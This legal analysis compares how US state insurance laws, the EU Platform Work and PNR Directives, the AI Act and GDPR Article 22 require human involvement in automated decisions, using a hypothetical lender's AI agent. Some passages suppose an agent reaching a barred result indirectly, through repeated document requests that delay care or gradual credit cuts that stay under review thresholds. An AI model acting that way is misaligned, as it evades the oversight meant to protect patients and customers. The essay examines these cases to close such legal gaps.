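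The words "in whole or in part" describe the reason for the refusal, not how much of the work the software did. If software refuses a request partly because the treatment looks unnecessary and partly because a form is late, the ban applies. But the insurer may use software to sort requests, summarise records and suggest an answer, as long as the tool draws on the patient's own records and does not rely "solely on a group dataset". A tool that recommends 17 days in a nursing home only because similar patients stayed 17 days would break this rule.

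The list of banned acts does not include approving a request, which makes sense because patients rarely need protection from approvals. However, the sentence about who may determine medical necessity would also cover approvals if read literally.

SB 1120 is more specific than the European guidelines on human involvement about who the human reviewer must be and what they must consider. Like the guidelines, it sets no minimum time per case.

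### What a doctor's signature is worth

In the best-known allegation of rushed medical review, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx compared each diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and set aside the mismatches for a doctor to sign. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

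Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI. Although patients could still be left with the bill, Cigna said the software did not deny anyone care because it ran after treatment.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their insurance plans promised a medical director's decision on medical necessity, and that a signature in a batch does not provide one. In March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. The judge decided only whether the claims were legally sufficient to continue, not whether the 1.2-second figure is right or the practice was unlawful.

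If ProPublica's account is accurate, a licensed doctor issued every refusal, which might have satisfied a law that required only a doctor's decision. Those refusals would not satisfy SB 1120, because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. The employee in the lender example took five times as long and still had no time to open a file.

Newer state laws address this problem in different ways. Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from another source. A director who reads only an agent's summary and accepts its conclusion would have trouble meeting that standard. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars the use of an automated decision system to make an adverse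 determination "wholly or partly". Because that wording covers the software's share of the work, a Texas insurer whose doctors routinely adopt a software recommendation is in a weaker legal position than a California insurer whose doctors do the same.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. Since 2024, federal rules have required a physician or other appropriate professional to review any full or partial denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field, but not necessarily the same specialty as the treating doctor. "Review" is a weaker word than California's "made", because someone can review a decision that software drafted.

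The rules make up for some of this by specifying what evidence a decision must be based on. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told plans that they may use an algorithm to assist them but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end the care based on that prediction alone.

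### Suspending a worker's account in the EU

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate the contractual relationship or the account" of such a person, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment".

The article sets no minimum length for a suspension, so a human would have to impose even a one-hour block. Under the GDPR, Dutch judges and the Dutch regulator disagreed about whether Uber's temporary blocks affected drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The directive's rule also lacks Article 22's exceptions for contract and consent. Under the directive's preamble, consent isn't a valid basis for processing these workers' data, because people who depend on a platform often can't refuse.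 The rule on human decisions protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

The directive is much vaguer about the human. Article 10(5) requires only "a human being" and does not specify what that person must know or read. The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. That protection addresses the AEPD's worry about reviewers who are afraid to disagree with a system. But the directive does not expressly require the person who suspends an account to be one of these overseers.

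A platform could therefore try to comply by having an employee approve suspensions in batches, the way Cigna's doctors reportedly worked. This would be risky, because a court that follows the Amsterdam judges' approach to Uber's risk team would examine what the employee contributed, and a purely symbolic approval fits badly with the directive's aim of having a human take these decisions. The platform must also give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. This requirement is a weaker safeguard than it used to be, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a decision that no employee thought about.

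Article 11 gives workers further rights after a decision is made. They can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Although the article is headed "Human review", its text does not expressly require a human to carry out the review. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Article 11 does not apply to workers who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms, so it may exclude some self-employed drivers. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion.

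Platforms must also evaluate the impact of individual automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform has to take steps to prevent more such decisions, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. These evaluations could reveal patterns that no single courier can see, such as software that offers less work to people who have been ill. But a courier could be affected by such a pattern for up to two years before the next evaluation.

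In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on platform work that relies more on review after a decision is made. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), workers will be able to request a review "with appropriate human involvement" of significant automated decisions that harm them, including suspensions and refusals to pay. Because workers have to request the review, a platform could let software suspend them before a human looks at the case.

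The order matters to workers' income. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't show how often platforms deactivate workers wrongly in general. But for the workers who were cleared, a right to ask for a review still meant losing access to work while they waited.

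### Most EU countries missed the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so. According to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

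On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). The Commission can also take them to the CJEU, which may fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a whistleblower directive.

In the other 23 countries, workers generally can't yet enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds governments and must first be written into national law. If an app automatically suspends a courier in Berlin, the courier still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and argue that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing and affected them "significantly", while a courier in Milan should be able to point to a national rule that a human must decide.

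### Checking airline passengers by hand

When people book flights, airlines record details such as names, dates, routes and means of payment. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR (passenger name record) Directive, airlines send these details to a government office called a passenger information unit. The unit looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Its software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria the unit has set in advance.

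If the software finds a possible match, the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means" before passing the data or the result to the police or another competent authority. That authority may not rely only on the automated processing to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them.

*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights network EDRi, cites a Commission finding that the software wrongly identified five out of six people it matched. The figure comes from the individual reviews, so reviewers rejected most of its matches. EDRi regards the error rate as proof that the method is unsuitable, but it is also evidence that human reviewers disagree with the machine, and few other systems offer evidence this clear.

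In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case brought by a Belgian human rights organisation, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. The passenger information unit must have enough staff and equipment to do its reviews. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that countries must also set clear, precise and objective criteria that let the unit's staff verify a match. The Portuguese regulator had demanded much the same of the university that wanted to score students for cheating. The commentary adds that passengers must be able to learn enough about their case to decide whether to go to court.

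The judges also restricted the software itself. Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, they ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. Their second reason applies well beyond airports. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, an individual review could become pointless because the reviewer has nothing to check, and the passenger would struggle to challenge the result in court.

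This applies less clearly to a language model that the unit trains once and then leaves unchanged. Such a model does not rewrite its own criteria, so a government could argue that the first reason doesn't cover it. The second reason still would if the model's matches could not be explained. Both reasons would count against an AI agent that chooses for itself which details of a booking look suspicious.

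### Reaching the same result by other steps

An AI agent can have the same effect as an act reserved for a human without performing that act, even if nobody designed it to. For example, an agent that is told to lower spending but cannot deny claims may learn to ask for more documents, because that also lowers spending.

Suppose a Californian insurer's AI agent doubts that a patient needs a knee operation. It asks the surgeon for her notes, a week later for an X-ray, and a week after that for a clearer copy. The surgeon's office gives up, although no doctor at the insurer has refused the operation. SB 1120 partly covers this because it bans software from delaying care as well as denying it. But the ban applies only if the delay is based at least partly on medical necessity, and the insurer would call the requests routine paperwork.

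The agent's records could show whether its assessment of the patient's medical need is causing the delay. That is the case if it requests extra documents for 40% of the operations it rates as doubtful and 3% of the others. The patient can't see those figures, so a regulator would have to ask for them. California's usual deadline of five business days is of limited help to her, because it starts only when the insurer has the information it reasonably needs.

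If a Medicare Advantage plan misses its deadline for a decision, the law treats the missed deadline as a denial, and the patient can appeal without proving why the plan was slow. This stops the plan from avoiding an appeal by never answering. However, the rule can't restore the weeks the patient lost, and it doesn't make a doctor review the case before the deadline passes.

The obvious alternative to suspending platform workers is to offer them less work. Deliveroo's system in Italy did something similar without an AI agent. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that the system had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

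The Platform Work Directive covers some small decisions without relying on the phrase "equivalent detriment". Its preamble explains that restricting an account means any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including restricted access to work assignments. If software bars a courier from Friday evening shifts because of a poor reliability score, it has restricted his account, and a human should have made that decision.

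Lower priority is harder to classify. An app that offers a job to one courier withholds it from others. If each of these choices were a restriction, a human would have to assign every delivery, and the directive clearly accepts that platforms assign work automatically. A sensible dividing line would be the reason for the lower priority. If a courier misses a job because the software has marked him as unreliable, rather than because he is two kilometres further away, the platform has imposed a limit on him personally. The directive does not draw this line explicitly, and platforms will resist it, since most of them combine distance and past behaviour in a single ranking.

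If lower priority is not a restriction, the courier has to rely on "equivalent detriment". Suppose he normally gets 40 jobs a week at €6 each, or €240. An agent reduces his share by 10% every week for six weeks. By the sixth week he gets about 21 jobs and earns €128. He has lost about €428 in total, slightly more than a 12-day suspension would have cost him, although no single reduction cost him more than €24 a week.

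The directive does not specify the length of the suspension against which equivalent detriment is measured. A human must decide even a one-hour suspension, which might cost a courier €10, so he could argue that any decision that costs him €10 is of equivalent detriment. That argument is probably too broad, because the preamble justifies the rule by the "serious impact" of these decisions, and a court is more likely to compare his loss with a suspension that seriously harms him. His stronger argument is that a reduction lasts. Even the first cut, if the agent never reverses it, costs him as much over ten weeks as a week's suspension.

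A platform would reply that Article 10(5) refers to a "decision", in the singular, and that none of the six reductions was serious when the agent made it. The preamble mentions "a set of decisions" and "the lack of a decision", but only when it describes the right to an explanation. This wording helps a courier who wants to know why he now gets so little work. It is weaker support for the claim that a human should have intervened beforehand, because lawmakers referred to a set of decisions in the preamble but not in Article 10(5).

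So "equivalent detriment" should cover an agent's decision to cut a courier's offers to almost nothing in one step, whatever the platform calls it, but it may well not cover the same cut made gradually. Article 10(5) also omits refusals to pay, which Article 11 lists separately from suspensions when it requires written reasons. A platform could therefore argue that software may repeatedly withhold small sums, such as €6.

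The PNR Directive is the hardest of the three to get round in this way because it requires human review so early. An agent in a passenger information unit could flag the same traveller ten times, but it could not pass any flag to the police until a person had checked it. But the protection covers only this booking data, and a border agency may have other software.

None of these laws applies to the lender. To compare their designs, the table assumes that a legislature copied each one for credit accounts. In the copy of California's law, unreliability as a borrower replaces medical necessity.

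| Event | Copy of SB 1120 | Copy of the Platform Work Directive | Copy of the PNR Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 timed messages | Software may send them | Software may send them | Software may send them, but not on the strength of an unchecked note |
| 6 refusals to waive a fee | A human must refuse | Software may probably refuse | A human must check the note before a refusal relies on it |
| 8 routings to a slower queue | A human must decide, if the delay reflects her unreliability | Software may probably decide | As for the refusals |
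| 5 cuts to the credit limit | A human must decide | A human must probably decide, because a cut restricts the account | As for the refusals |
| 1 note, "unreliable payer" | Software may write it | Software may write it | A human must check it before anyone uses it |
| Account closure | A qualified human must decide after considering her history | A human must decide, but the law does not list what to consider | A human must check the note, and the closure can't rest on software alone |

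Over the 90 days, the Californian design would require up to 19 human decisions before the closure, and the European platform design would require five. The PNR design could require just one, a check of the note on the day the agent wrote it. That check would come earliest of the three, so an employee who noticed that the lender's own payment system had failed could have prevented much of what followed.

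The weakness of the PNR design is that an agent might never store an opinion that an employee could check. It could reread the customer's payment history each time, reach the same conclusion and refuse the waiver. A legislature that copied the design would have to require the agent to record its evaluations of people before acting on them.

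## The EU AI Act: oversight duties and the exemption for narrow tasks

The sector rules reserve certain acts for a human, whereas the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the software. It places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or have one developed under their own name, and on deployers, which use one. A lender that builds an agent to manage its own accounts is both. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

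A high-risk system stays high-risk under the AI Act even if a person carefully reviews every case, because the classification depends on the system's intended use. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human review takes a decision outside the ban on solely automated decisions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk classification "simply by adding ... a requirement for human involvement". The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

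### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. One listed use is evaluating people's creditworthiness. Safety components of products such as machinery are classified as high-risk under a separate rule. Companies may use high-risk systems, but have to meet extra requirements.

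A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This definition works well for a credit-scoring model, which does one thing, but many agents can do almost anything with a customer database. The draft treats such general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in all its materials, an approach *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows the agent assessing borrowers. If the provider has properly ruled out credit assessment and a lender that buys the agent uses it to assess credit anyway, the lender takes on the provider's duties.

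The draft deals less well with an agent that starts evaluating people without being told to. A lender may tell its agent only to reduce missed payments, and the agent may begin sorting customers into reliable and unreliable to do so. The lender could truthfully say that it never intended a credit assessment. But if it gave the agent payment histories and control over credit limits, that use was easy to foresee, and the lender should have described or prevented it.

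### Four kinds of exempt task

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if its task is too minor to influence the substance of a decision. The provider has to show that at least one of four descriptions fits. The examples below are from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Performing a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
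| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Checking officials' past benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
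| Preparing an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide the case |

Human review can matter for these exemptions because it helps show how minor the software's task is. For example, the European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must check the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The employee in the lender example approved the agent's summaries without opening any payment history, so the lender could not rely on the Commission's example.

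A system with a listed use that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption and is always high-risk, however narrow its task. The people it profiles need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, software checks whether recruiters are departing from their company's usual hiring pattern, a task that would normally be exempt. But it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it loses the exemption.

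Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, though. A shop's software may profile customers to recommend shoes, but Annex III does not list that use, so the software does not need the exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. Before releasing the system, they must document their assessment and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the registration requirement but kept it. Authorities can request the assessment, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

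### An agent built from exempt parts

Suppose a lender divides its agent into four programs. The first converts customers' letters into text, the second sorts the letters by topic, the third writes notes on how reliably customers pay, and the fourth adjusts credit limits. The first two look like narrow procedural tasks, so the lender might claim that those two programs are exempt.

The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. Exemptions for individual parts then no longer apply. The draft expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, if these "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". A procedural tool can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the examination of an individual case. A program that translates letters for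 staff who handle changes of address would probably stay exempt, but not if an agent used its translations to assess borrowers.

This resembles the cumulative reading of Article 22, but it combines pieces of software rather than effects on a person. It determines the lender's duties and does not give the customer a right based on the total effect of 60 actions on her.

### Oversight of a system and involvement in a decision

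Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks, as IAPP's *EU AI Act*, a comparison by an association of privacy professionals, summarises it. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits
- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
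- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when they use it to make, or help make, decisions about them. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that they must not rely too heavily on the output, as the employee in the lender example almost certainly did.

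Article 27 also requires lenders that use a listed credit system to assess its impact on fundamental rights. Mike cites research by Rintamäki and colleagues, who found that no EU country's guidance on GDPR impact assessments fully covered Article 27's requirements. A lender that reuses its GDPR assessment may therefore miss some of these requirements.

Most of these duties concern a person's ability to step in and do not require anyone to look at each decision. The one exception is when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must then generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers could have required a check of each result for credit too, but they did not.

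Under the Act, as under the RBI's guidance in India, a lender could therefore provide good oversight without anyone opening a customer's file. One trained employee might monitor the agent's overall results across 10,000 accounts, with the power to pause it or reverse any action. That could satisfy Article 14, but the employee would not be meaningfully involved in a decision to cut one customer's credit limit.

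The difference is greater for agents because they act faster than people can react. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and that Article 14 may therefore require providers to build in oversight beforehand. One such measure would be to restrict how far an agent may reduce a customer's limit without approval. This could protect customers better than a tired reviewer, but the ICO would not count it as human involvement.

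*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws fall short on the quality of human oversight. The AI Act is more detailed than the GDPR about what overseers must be able to do, but it does not limit how many cases one person may handle.

### What the person affected can ask for

Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain an AI system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

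The article covers decisions that a human made with a system's help, so it applies to cases that Article 22 does not. But it gives no right to contest the decision or have a human reconsider it. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right it grants.

### Sarra's objection

Claudio Sarra, who proposed the strict test for human intervention, sees a conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. As Mike summarises the argument, Article 14 of the AI Act requires competent humans to oversee high-risk systems, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. By complying with the AI Act, a lender could therefore remove a customer's rights to contest a decision and obtain human intervention, leaving her only the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act.

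Meeting the AI Act's oversight duty does not automatically take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An employee who watches an agent's work on 10,000 accounts may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but the agent's decisions remain solely automated, so any with a significant effect still fall under Article 22. The AI Act also applies without prejudice to data protection law, so designating someone as an overseer does not change what "solely" means in the GDPR.

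If the lender goes further and has an employee study each customer's payment history before closing an account, Article 22 no longer applies, unless the agent's assessment is itself a decision under the SCHUFA ruling. When Article 22 does not apply, the customer loses the right to have a person review the decision afterward. But the AI Act did not require the employee to study the history, and the customer received the human judgment that Article 22 is meant to encourage. *Déjà vu?* (2025) concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR. It would do so here, because the customer could still ask how the agent had influenced the employee.

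Sarra's warning has most force when the review is poor but well documented. Suppose that, to comply with Article 14, the lender has given its employee a training certificate, written authority to overrule the agent and a button to do so. The employee then approves the closure in six seconds. The lender can show a court far more documents than Uber could in Amsterdam, although the employee contributed no more. If the court mistakes those documents for proof of involvement, the customer loses her rights under Article 22 without receiving any human judgment. Courts can prevent this without adopting Sarra's strict test by requiring evidence of what the employee did in her case.

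### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The European Commission gives the postponed dates in its draft guidelines:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
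| Products and safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lender therefore has no duties under Articles 14 and 26 yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, although one could argue that Article 86 itself has applied since August 2026 because it is in a different part of the Act. The Omnibus did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR, which is the subject of a separate proposal.

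Modulos, another compliance vendor, explains that the duties do not apply to systems on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. A lender that starts using its agent in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years, though this might be hard if upgrading the agent's language model counts as a significant change.

### Whether account servicing counts as credit assessment

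The Annex III entry covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, and accepts that a score can be a label. The label "unreliable payer" fits this description well. The answers in the table are inferences from applying the draft to each part of the agent's work as if a separate system did only that part.

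| Task | Credit assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing messages | No | Sorting customers is outside the entry if it plays no part in assessing credit |
| Refusing fee waivers | Probably not | The task is closer to pricing, which is outside even when it uses credit data |
| Routing to a slower queue | Probably not | It affects how soon she gets help, not whether she gets credit |
| Writing the note | Probably | It is a label for how reliably she pays, and it affects her credit |
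| Cutting the credit limit | Probably | The draft treats offers of a higher limit as an essential service |
| Recommending closure | Probably | It could end her access to credit because of how she pays |

The lender's best argument comes from another of the draft's examples, in which a system that monitors existing borrowers for early signs of default is not high-risk. The lender could add that the entry protects people seeking credit, and this customer already had it.

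But the example covers only systems used "solely" for internal prudential purposes, meaning the lender's management of its own financial risk. Once the agent uses its findings to cut her limit, the monitoring is no longer only internal. It would also be odd to treat software that decides whether to raise a limit as high-risk, but not software that lowers one. The lender would have a better case if the account were a premium credit card, which is not considered essential under the draft.

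If the note, the cuts or the closure recommendation bring the agent under Annex III, the whole agent is probably high-risk, including the parts that only send messages. Article 6(3) would not exempt the agent, because it profiles the customer. From December 2027, unless the agent was already in use, the lender would have to tell the customer about the agent, arrange competent oversight and explain the closure if she asked. It would not have to make anyone look at the five cuts before they took effect.

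If the lender wins the argument, its duties under the Act are much lighter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that agents outside the high-risk categories still fall under the Act's transparency rules, so the lender would generally have to tell her when she was dealing with an AI system. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since it does not depend on how the AI Act classifies the agent.

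## Whether small decisions can be added together

Whether Article 22 protects the lender's customer depends largely on whether a court assesses the agent's 60 actions separately or together. If it assesses them separately, it will find five £100 credit cuts that may each be serious enough and 55 other actions that probably aren't. If it assesses them together, it will find that software cut her credit by a quarter and cost her £72 in fees within 90 days. A court can assess them together under the cumulative reading of Article 22, but not under the single-decision reading. No CJEU ruling has added together the effects of separate decisions or forbidden courts from doing so.

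### The case for adding

Mike defends the cumulative reading at length. In his version, automated steps that run continuously or follow one another can trigger Article 22 together if their total effect on someone's livelihood, credit, services or public benefits is serious enough. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Article 22 exists to protect people from automated power that no human checks.
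2. In SCHUFA, the CJEU refused to let that protection fall away because companies had split a process into parts.
3. A series of small automated steps can affect a person as much as one large decision.
4. Courts should therefore assess linked steps together.

The rule's history supports the claim about its purpose. But lawmakers also attached conditions that exclude many automated decisions that no human checks, including nearly all film recommendations. Someone can agree with the purpose and still think lawmakers meant to pursue it only where a single decision is serious.

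SCHUFA gives the argument less support than Mike suggests. OQ's case involved one score and one refused loan. The refusal was serious by itself, so the CJEU had no small effects to add up, and its ruling is about where in a process a decision lies. The Court's method is more useful here than its result. It chose between two interpretations and rejected the one that left a gap in protection, whether or not SCHUFA and the bank had meant to create that gap. This matters for agents because they work in small steps anyway, unlike the controller in Mike's example, which splits a process into minor steps to avoid any decisive moment.

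The effects of small decisions can largely be added together. Five cuts of £100 reduce the customer's credit limit from £2,000 to £1,500, just as one cut of £500 would. If the agent cut her limit by £10 at a time, each cut would be only 0.5% of the original limit, but 200 of them would take away all her credit. A court that judged each cut only by its size might never find a serious one. Gradual cuts do give her time to pay off her balance or find another lender, but they are also easier to miss because no single letter shows how much she is losing overall.

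The cumulative reading also needs a rule for which steps to count together. Two unrelated banks that each refuse someone a small overdraft may do as much harm as one bank that refuses a large one, but nobody would call their refusals a single decision. Mike does not give a precise rule, and he asks regulators for guidance on when a sequence of steps crosses the threshold.

### The case for taking each decision alone

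The singular "a decision" in Article 22 favours the single-decision reading, and the UK's Article 22A also uses the singular. Lawmakers could have referred to several decisions at once, as they did elsewhere. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment if a systematic automated evaluation of people leads to "decisions" with significant effects, and the preamble to the Platform Work Directive mentions "a set of decisions".

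A plural alone does not settle whether small decisions can be added together, because it can mean several decisions that are each serious. The ICO's draft guidance has the same ambiguity. It applies to systems that make "a decision (or decisions)" about a person, but the next condition is that "the decision" is significant.

A stronger argument is that companies need to know in advance whether a ban applies to them. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land puts Uber's fine of August 2026 at about 1.85% of turnover. Suppose a court considered a £400 loss of credit serious, and the lender reached that level only with its fourth cut. If only the fourth cut broke the law, the customer would already have lost £300 of credit without protection. If all four did, the first cut would have been lawful when the agent made it and become unlawful weeks later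 because of the cuts that followed.

A defender of the cumulative reading can answer that the lender should look ahead, because potential effects also count under WP251. This answer works for repeated cuts, since a lender that lets an agent keep cutting the same customer's limit can foresee a large total. It works less well for an agent that chooses its own steps, because the lender may not know beforehand which effects it will need to add up.

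Adding small decisions together also risks extending Article 22 to much of the software that people use every day, if any long series can cross the threshold. For example, someone who follows a video service's recommendation every evening for three years has followed about 1,100 of them, and together they may well have influenced her behaviour and choices.

The single-decision reading also protects people more than it first seems to. According to CNIL, the Dutch data protection authority found that even Uber's temporary blocks significantly affected drivers, so it did not need to add them together. A court could likewise find that each cut to a credit limit has a legal effect, or that a note on file was the real decision behind later refusals.

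Mike argues that an impact assessment under the GDPR has to cover a system's combined effect on people over time. A defender of the single-decision reading could reply that gradual harm should be addressed there. But the lender writes the assessment for itself, and the assessment gives the customer no right to contest anything.

### How far the cases go

Few of the national rulings Mike relies on clearly add small decisions together. He describes the rulings as a consistent response to processing whose individual steps are unremarkable, but the record is more mixed.

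He says that in the 2021 Ola judgment, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited Ola from continuing its automated fines and recognised that even modest fines had a profound cumulative effect on drivers' livelihoods. Other accounts of the judgment support neither claim. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that the court required Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, and Latest Laws reported that the finding concerned deductions from one driver's earnings. The court reasoned that the penalties affected drivers' contractual rights, which is as true of one €10 fine as of 50 of them. The judgment therefore fits the single-decision reading better, because the court treated a small penalty as enough by itself.

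Mike also thinks the court's handling of ride allocation leaves room for future claims, because the judges considered the available facts before they turned to what the drivers had to prove. He infers that drivers with evidence of lost income over a long period might succeed even if each allocation was innocuous, and concludes that claimants lack evidence rather than a legal principle. This is too optimistic, because even drivers with perfect records of every ride would still need a court to accept that it may add the rides together.

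The best support for the cumulative reading comes from two rulings that Mike does not cite. He relies on the 2021 finding that ride allocation had only short-term economic effects, which did not meet an "impactful, long-term or lasting" standard. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. According to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), the court counted assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions, along with fraud scores and deactivations. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22 but still granted most of the drivers' requests. It must therefore have found that matching drivers with passengers affected the drivers significantly.

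It is hard to see how one match could do that if a ride earns a driver €12. The judges seem to have considered what the system does to a driver over time, but neither Metikoš nor WageIndicator describes them as adding up the effects of separate rides. The drivers had asked how the matching and pricing systems worked, not why one of them had missed a particular passenger, so the court could assess each system as a continuing practice. Its rulings are compatible with the cumulative reading but do not adopt it.

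Italy's data protection authority came closer to adding small decisions together in a case about the delivery company Deliveroo, separate from the Bologna court's ruling on the company's shifts. The authority found that Article 22 covered a system that ranked riders and so determined who could book delivery slots at peak hours. According to Mike's account of the decision, no single shift was decisive, but the pattern of allocation shaped riders' earnings and career prospects. This is the clearest example of a regulator looking at a pattern of decisions. However, the slots followed from each rider's rank, so after SCHUFA a court could reach the same result by treating the rank itself as the decision.

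An Austrian case has a similar structure. The public employment service sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work, using data such as age, gender and health. Its counsellors gave the middle group intensive help and the lowest group less. The data protection authority found the processing unlawful, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the decision because a statute justified the processing in the public interest. Mike takes the case as confirmation that effects accumulate, and they do, but they all result from one classification, so nobody had to combine separate decisions.

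The ICO's closest example concerns a factory worker whose pay for each shift is set by an algorithm that predicts the worker's productivity. Nobody reviews the result. The ICO considers this solely automated decision-making that can have significant effects. Suppose the worker normally earns £120 a shift and the algorithm pays 3% less. The worker loses £3.60 per shift, or £792 over 220 shifts. The ICO does not explain whether the loss per shift or the total counts. On the cumulative reading, the yearly loss makes the system's decisions serious. On the single-decision reading, each rate determines what the employer owes for that shift, which is a legal effect however small the difference. The ICO's conclusion is plausible on either reading, so the example doesn't show which one is correct.

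### Missing an opportunity and losing standing

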